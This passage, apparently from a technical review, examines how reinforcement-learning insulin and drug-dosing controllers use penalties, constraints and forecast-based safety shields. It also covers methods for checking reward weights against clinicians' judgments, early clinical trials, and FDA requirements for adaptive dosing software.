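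The table shows each algorithm's time in range without the shield, then how many percentage points the shield added on new patients.

| Algorithm | Training patients | New patients | Gain, type 1 | Gain, type 2 with pump | Gain, type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
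| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

These are large gains for a method that does not change the policy, although each figure averages only three training runs. The shield did little for PCPO because it can only choose among the doses a policy proposes. The shield also made glucose more variable for three algorithms in type 2 diabetes without a pump. Kwon and colleagues think the rescue carbohydrates caused this by raising glucose suddenly.

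Low-glucose events also continued with the shield. In type 1 diabetes, their rate fell from 12.4% to 5.5% under CPO and was still between 4% and 10% across the eight algorithms.

Forecast errors are probably one reason. Kwon and colleagues chose the 10 mg/dL margin because it is about twice the forecast's typical error of 4.4 mg/dL in their main accuracy test. In a separate test on unseen patients with type 1 diabetes, the average error was 13 mg/dL for adults, 16 for adolescents and 30 for children. If those errors are unbiased and follow a bell curve, the forecast at any given moment has about a 27% chance of being more than 10 mg/dL too high for an adult, and about a 40% chance for a child. The guarantee still holds with an α this large, but it is very weak.

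The shield also has gaps that the theorem doesn't cover. It pauses the forecast check when glucose is between 60 and 80, because small errors in that range made the shield recommend rescue carbohydrates repeatedly. It also makes dangerous doses less likely instead of blocking them. At the mildest setting, it multiplies a dangerous dose's relative probability by about 0.007. If a policy gives a dangerous dose a 99% probability and a safe one 1%, the dangerous dose still has a 40% chance of being chosen. The strictest setting cuts that to about 0.003%.

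For the seven working algorithms, the shield intervened in roughly 30% of decisions, so it was effectively a second controller rather than a safeguard used only in emergencies. The forecasts also used the time and size of the next scheduled meal, which a real system might not have. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that unannounced meals or acute stress could make the forecasts wrong.

A shield's effect depends heavily on what it measures. Another shield, in *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025), checks every proposed dose against a 30-minute forecast, with a safety margin based on the forecast's recent errors. The weighted average of the forecast must stay above 120 mg/dL, and glucose must not fall too fast. If a dose fails, the system searches for the largest one that passes. Fixed rules then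 cap active insulin and limit late-night doses.

In theory, the two forecast tests together allow only a 2% chance of error. Yet in three virtual adults, glucose was below 70 for 9.1%, 7.6% and 1.7% of the time. This was much better than a conventional controller's 24.8%, 13.4% and 10.0%, but two of the three patients missed the clinical goal of under 4%. The 2% applies only to the next half hour, while rapid-acting insulin takes 90 minutes or more to peak. The system also skips the forecast check when glucose is high and rising, which is when a controller is most likely to give several large doses in a row.

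### Which limit holds when something goes wrong?

| | In training | On a new patient | When the sensor is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | The agent trades harm against reward | The policy keeps the trade-off it learned, even if the patient responds differently | The policy may have learned a margin, but only for errors like those in training |
| Constraint | Average cost meets the limit if training succeeds | Nothing enforces the limit any more | The limit may apply to readings and not to true glucose |
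| Forecast-based shield | No effect if added afterwards | Works as well as the forecast does for that patient | The margin has to cover sensor error as well as forecast error |

Unlike penalties and constraints, a shield still acts after training, which is the best argument for having one. But a shield that reads the same sensor as the policy can fail at the same time. Suppose glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute and the sensor lags by ten minutes. The reading is then 20 mg/dL too high, which is twice the margin in Kwon and colleagues' shield, before counting any forecast error.

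A check is more useful if it relies on different information from the dosing policy. The pump records every dose it gives, so a cap on active insulin works even when the glucose reading is wrong. *Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) chooses each meal dose by penalizing low and high glucose unequally, then caps the dose according to how much insulin is still active. The penalties balance lows against highs in everyday dosing, and the cap limits the harm if the glucose forecast is badly wrong.

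### What insulin pumps already do

Many commercial insulin pumps have a simple shield called low-glucose suspend, which stops insulin delivery when the sensor reading falls below a threshold. Some newer pumps stop delivery earlier, when they forecast low glucose. Both kinds of shield work without information about how the controller chose its doses.

Kwon and colleagues compared their predictive shield with a set of fixed rules modelled partly on this feature. The rules block insulin doses when glucose is below 100 and falling, and force rescue carbohydrates below 70. Above 250, they force a correction dose unless a lot of insulin is already active. In type 1 diabetes, the fixed rules cut CPO's rate of low-glucose events from 12.4% to 1.8%, compared with 5.5% for the predictive shield. But they also raised the rate of high-glucose events from 0.3% to 7.1%, while the shield kept it at 0.2%.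 With PPO-Lag, the fixed rules lowered time in range from 78.7% to 73.2%.

Kwon and colleagues blame a cycle in which forced corrections cause lows and forced carbohydrates then cause highs. This cycle comes from these particular rules more than from suspension, because a pump that only suspends insulin forces neither corrections nor carbohydrates. The simulated rules also left background insulin running, whereas a real pump stops it. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of how well low-glucose suspend works in practice.

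Suspending the pump has no effect on insulin already delivered. By the four-hour rule of thumb, a patient who took 3 units an hour ago still has 2.25 units active. If the pump normally delivers 1 unit of background insulin an hour, suspending it for an hour withholds only that 1 unit. This may be enough to prevent mildly low blood sugar, but after a large overdose the patient still needs sugar.

Suspending insulin is practical because a false alarm does little harm. An hour without background insulin usually raises glucose only modestly, so the pump can act on an unreliable reading. Stopping a vasopressor suddenly can make a patient's blood pressure collapse within minutes, so a shield for vasopressors would need a different fallback, such as keeping the current dose and calling a clinician.

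## Who chooses the weights, and how can a reward be checked before use?

The research team usually chooses the weights, and each team does it differently. *GUIDE* notes that rewards for type 1 diabetes have no standard form. For low blood glucose alone, teams working on this disease have ended episodes at 10, 39 and 70 mg/dL.

*GUIDE* bases its reward weights, slopes of 7 below the target range and 2 above it, on earlier work on glucose forecasting. That work trained a model with a custom error score to make its forecasts more accurate at dangerous glucose levels. This is a sensible way to train a forecasting model, but it doesn't show how much high glucose a patient should accept to avoid low glucose.

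### What a weight commits a patient to

Every glucose reward implies a trade-off between high and low glucose, which a designer can calculate before training. For a patient who would otherwise be at 125 mg/dL, the table shows how many hours at 250 mg/dL would lower the total reward as much as one hour at 40 mg/dL, ignoring discounting.

| Reward | Hours at 250 accepted to avoid one hour at 40 |
|---|---|
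| Binary (time in range) | 1 |
| *GUIDE*'s glucose reward | 1.3 |
| Kovatchev risk | 1.6 |
| Magni risk | 4.9 |
| Kwon and colleagues' cost | 6.7 |
| Tromsø group's "T1D" reward | 132 |

The highest rate is more than 100 times the lowest, for the same disease and two readings. At a rate of 132 hours, the agent would accept five and a half days at 250 to avoid one hour at 40. An agent rarely faces such a choice, but a clinician can judge "five and a half days" much more easily than a penalty of −100.

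The reward inside the target range also affects these trade-offs. *GUIDE*'s glucose reward gives a day with 23 hours at 125 and one hour at 40 a score of about 25,100, and a full day at 150 about 15,700. Most clinicians would choose the second day, which has no lows and is entirely in range. The designer could reverse the order by changing only the low-side slope, but would have to raise it from 7 to about 33. Flattening the reward between 125 and 150 would also help.

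### Tuning the weights or inferring them from doctors

Researchers probably set weights most often by trial and error. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 studies of reinforcement learning for driving. Eight research teams told them how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them until the agent drove well enough. Some dosing rewards were developed in a similar way. Fox and colleagues chose their terminal penalty by experiment, and De Carlo and colleagues removed their zero rule for toxicity and later restored it.

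With this method, the weights may suit only the algorithm and training time that the designer used, so a longer training run can produce behaviour the designer never saw. Knox and colleagues consider tuning appropriate in two cases. A designer can tune a shaping term that is separate from the goal, or change the goal after the agent's behaviour shows that the designer had misunderstood what was wanted.

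A second approach is to infer the reward from doctors' past doses, as *OMG-RL* does for heparin. The algorithm searches for a reward under which the recorded doses would be good choices. This avoids asking doctors for numbers, but many different rewards can explain the same doses. For example, a reward of zero for everything explains any doses, because no choice is better than another. The method can also treat a constraint as a goal. If doctors let glucose run high at night because too few nurses are on duty to treat a low, the inferred reward may favor high glucose.

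### Letting patients draw the reward

Patients may disagree about how to weigh low glucose against high glucose. Someone who has had a seizure from low glucose may accept more highs than someone worried about their eyesight. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) presents PAINT, a system meant to let patients express such preferences without writing a formula.

The patient looks at a chart of past glucose readings and insulin doses and draws a line below it, varying between −1 and +1, to show how close the controller was at each moment to what the patient wants. A neural network learns to predict this line, then scores the rest of the patient's records. The researchers preferred this to asking the patient which of two records is better, because insulin acts for hours and a single comparison doesn't show which dose the patient liked.

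PAINT limits the effect of these preferences by starting from a "safe" policy, which the researchers trained to minimise the Magni risk. It then looks for a policy π that maximises:

$$\lambda\,Q(s, \pi(s)) - \left(\pi(s) - \pi_{\text{safe}}(s)\right)^2$$

Q is the estimated return under the patient's own reward, and the second term penalises doses that differ from the safe policy's. The patient controls λ with a slider. When λ is zero, the system follows the safe policy, and higher values give the patient's preferences more weight.

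This is a penalty rather than a hard limit, so a high enough λ can override it. It also compares doses one at a time, and Laidlaw and colleagues' results show that staying close to a safe policy's doses doesn't guarantee safe glucose levels.

The tests of PAINT used three virtual patients: an adult, an adolescent and a child. Formulas generated the labels in place of lines drawn by real patients, and the table compares four of these formulas. The last column gives the total Magni risk over a ten-day test, which was 20,680 when the agent had no preference to follow.

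| What the labels reward | Aim | Change | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose from 70 to 180 | More time in range | +4.0 points | 20,430 |
| More insulin | More time in range | +6.4 points | 24,180 |
| Glucose above 70 | Less time below 70 | −0.6 points | 22,310 |
| Less insulin | Less time below 70 | −0.6 points | 28,480 |

All four achieved their aim, but labels that rewarded a way of dosing led to more risk than labels that rewarded a result. Rewarding less insulin reduced lows as much as rewarding glucose above 70 did, but it raised total risk by 38%, compared with 8%. This fits the rule, which Knox and colleagues take from standard textbooks, that designers should reward outcomes rather than their own ideas of how to reach them.

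Two further tests raise doubts about how closely PAINT follows instructions. In one, the labels rewarded extra insulin in the two hours before regular meals. Time in range after meals rose from 33% to 44%, but the agent gave the extra insulin after the meals instead of before. The researchers suggest the training records contained too little variation in doses before meals for the agent to learn from.

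In the other test, they reversed some of the labels to imitate mistakes. Performance held up even with 80% reversed, which they consider good for safety. But a network that learned accurately from those labels would have learned the opposite of the patient's preference. If the policy barely changed, most of the improvement may have come from something other than the labels.

Even reasonable advice from patients can be dangerous. A glucose sensor can read falsely low if the patient lies on it, and a controller may then wrongly cut insulin. To correct this, the researchers rewarded higher doses whenever the reading changed by more than 15 mg/dL in five minutes. This made glucose slightly more stable in their tests. But a real, rapid fall in glucose would also trigger the reward, and extra insulin would make the fall worse.

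### Checking a reward that doctors have used on patients

Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for driving rewards that work without retraining the agent, and most transfer easily to dosing. A good test case is the reward behind RL-DITR, an insulin system for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, because doctors have treated people with its advice. In Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, the reward for a glucose of g with a risk score of k is:

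$$r(g) = \begin{cases} -1 & g < 70 \\ 1 - \dfrac{\min(k,\ 15.5)}{7.75} & g \ge 70 \end{cases}$$

They call k the Magni risk, but its constants are Kovatchev's. The printed formula for k also has a misplaced bracket, which would make the reward −1 for every reading. Their system can't have used that version, because its estimated rewards rose and fell with patients' time in range. With the standard Kovatchev formula, the reward is 1 at about 112 mg/dL, 0 at 180 and −1 at about 219 and above.

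A designer can carry out six of the checks by reading the formula and the description around it:

| Question | Answer for RL-DITR |
|---|---|
| Does it reward a way of dosing instead of a result? | No, it scores only glucose |
| Could a harmful pattern go unpunished? | Yes, a low between the bedtime and breakfast readings costs nothing |
| Does it leave out an important outcome? | Yes, the depth of a low, since 65 and 30 both score −1 |
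| Does it count the same harm twice? | No, there is only one term |
| Did someone tune it to make the agent look good? | The curve comes from a published risk score, but the cap and the −1 for lows are additions |
| Could another team reproduce it? | Not from the printed formula |

*GUIDE* would do worse on the check for double counting. Its insulin term depends partly on the current glucose and its trend, which also affect the main glucose term, so the slopes of 7 and 2 don't show the full trade-off. Knox and his co-author Peter Stone also worked on *GUIDE*, so a complicated reward can be hard to read even for people who know the checks.

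The seventh check is whether the reward ranks two outcomes as a person would. Knox and colleagues compared a car that never leaves its parking space with one that crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine driving rewards they could test scored the crash higher.

For insulin, a clinician can rank pairs of patient-days, and the ranking can be compared with the reward's totals. RL-DITR scores seven readings a day. A day at a steady 200 mg/dL totals about −3.5, while a day with two readings of 40 and five ideal ones totals +3. Few clinicians would prefer the second day, because the patient needed emergency treatment twice.

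*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns many such comparisons into one score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the formula as:

$$\frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X₀ is the number tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. Suppose a clinician ranks 20 pairs of days without ties, and the reward puts 14 in the same order, puts 3 in the opposite order and scores 3 as ties. The coefficient is 11/√(20 × 17), or about 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and −1 is complete disagreement.

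The coefficient gives every pair equal weight, so confusing a fatal low with a mild high counts no more than confusing 120 with 130. The designer therefore has to include enough dangerous days and look at each disagreement. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) fairly argues that people can't practically check by hand whether a driving reward encourages bad behaviour, but many faults in a glucose reward are easy to find because it often depends on one number.

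### How much danger does the reward accept?

The last check is the most useful one for dosing. It finds the chance of disaster at which the agent would be indifferent between a gamble and a safe alternative. If the safe outcome has a return of B, a successful gamble C and a failed one A, the agent is indifferent when the chance of success, p, satisfies:

$$B = pC + (1-p)A$$

Knox and colleagues used this to find how often a car could crash before leaving it parked would earn more reward than driving it. Even the strictest of the nine rewards allowed a crash rate about 2,000 times their estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver.

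Suppose a cautious dose will leave a patient's next glucose reading unchanged. A larger dose will bring it either to the ideal level, where RL-DITR's reward is 1, or below 70, where the reward is −1.

| Glucose with the cautious dose (mg/dL) | Reward | Chance of a low that the agent would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.63 | 19% |
| 180 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 200 | −0.50 | 75% |
| 219 or more | −1.00 | Anything below 100% |

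A doctor would not knowingly accept a 75% chance of a low to correct a reading of 200. The calculation covers only one reading, and a low can also affect later readings. Wang and colleagues also trained the policy to copy doctors' doses, which discourages such risky doses. Still, very little of the system's protection against lows comes from the reward. The same calculation gives the chance of death that an agent would accept under a terminal penalty like the one Fox and colleagues used.

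Raising the penalty doesn't always fix a bad result. Knox and colleagues note that an agent that expects heavy penalties for crashing may learn never to drive, much as one of Fox and colleagues' virtual adolescents ended up with no insulin. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a competent policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. The final reward then still reflects the risk people are willing to accept.

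A designer can also test the penalties by halving and doubling each one, retraining, and comparing the time patients spend below 54 and above 250. If a small change in a weight changes which policy looks best, as in Yuan's cancer-dosing trials, the designer has to justify that weight with particular care. The designer can also calculate the reward for unusual inputs, such as a reading of 20 or 600, or a missing reading that the software has stored as 0. These tests should report clinical measures that are not part of the reward, because a policy can score well on the reward and still do badly on those measures.

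### What researchers have tried in people

Wang and colleagues tested RL-DITR on 16 hospital patients in Shanghai for up to five days each. Doctors could reject any insulin dose the system recommended, but they adopted 90%. Average glucose fell from 200 mg/dL on the first day to 155 mg/dL on the last. Patients also wore continuous glucose monitors, which the doctors did not use to choose treatment. On these monitors, time in range rose from 61% to 86%, while time below 70 mg/dL stayed almost the same, at 1.2% and 1.3%.

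The monitors are an independent check on the reward because they also record glucose at night, when the reward has no readings. But the trial had no comparison group, and patients who enter hospital for better glucose control and eat standard meals might improve anyway. No patient had severe hypoglycemia, but with 16 patients, that is consistent with a true rate of up to about 17%. The trial also can't show that the reward was safe, because the policy copied doctors during training and doctors reviewed its advice.

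A larger trial provides stronger evidence for computer-assisted dosing, but probably not for reinforcement learning. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, randomly assigned 149 hospital patients to doses from an AI system or from senior specialists. Time in range was 76.4% with the system and 73.6% with the specialists. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to +8.0 percentage points, so the system met the trial's standard of being no more than 6 points worse. Doctors followed 99% of its recommendations, and no patient in either group had severe hypoglycemia.

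Ying and colleagues cite *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) for the design of their system. That paper describes XGBoost, a prediction model, trained on hospital records. This kind of model learns to predict doses from past examples and needs no reward function. The trial by Ying and colleagues therefore appears to show that a system can match specialists without anyone choosing penalty weights.

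Reviews of "AI" dosing can easily hide this difference. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* includes Ying and colleagues' trial and cautions that "AI-assisted" covers many kinds of computation. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* describes a pilot trial in which a neural network controlled insulin about as well as an established algorithm (86.1% time in range against 87.5%) with a sixth of the computation. But a neural network can learn without a reward, so this result is not evidence for any particular penalty.

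Reinforcement learning has had more direct control over the sedative propofol. Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia*, let an agent adjust the drug every five seconds in 15 healthy volunteers. The agent tried to keep the bispectral index, a measure of brain activity, at a target. The index runs from 100 when a person is fully awake to 0 when the brain shows no electrical activity. The reward was minus the distance from the target:

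$$r = -|\text{measured index} - \text{target}|$$

This reward penalizes too much and too little sedation equally. It has no term for blood pressure or breathing, although Moore and colleagues warn that high doses can depress both. They set the discount factor γ at 0.69, so a reward 30 seconds later counts for 11% of its value, but propofol takes almost three minutes to reach its peak effect. The agent could partly compensate because its input showed whether the index was rising or falling.

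Even so, Moore and colleagues report more accurate and stable control than earlier studies achieved with other methods. The simple reward was easier to defend in healthy volunteers in a surgical facility than it would be in frail patients during an operation. More than a decade later, much of this research is still done in simulation. *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning* lists three studies of reinforcement learning for propofol from 2023 to 2025, and none involved giving the drug to people.

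### What regulators ask for

Regulators assess the finished dosing system rather than its reward. In the United States, the FDA treats software that automatically adjusts insulin delivery as a medical device, and the manufacturer has to show that it performs well in clinical use. The FDA accepts a simulator in place of animal trials, but using it doesn't remove that requirement.

If software changes after approval, patients may receive doses from a version that the FDA never reviewed. The FDA allows manufacturers to submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. Retraining an agent with a different penalty could change any of its doses, so a manufacturer would need to include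 the retraining in the plan or seek a new review.

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends testing reinforcement learning prospectively before hospitals use it, and using it to support clinicians' judgment rather than replace it. A prospective test of a dosing agent could start by recording its recommended doses without giving them. Clinicians could then look for risky doses that the reward permits before any patient receives them.
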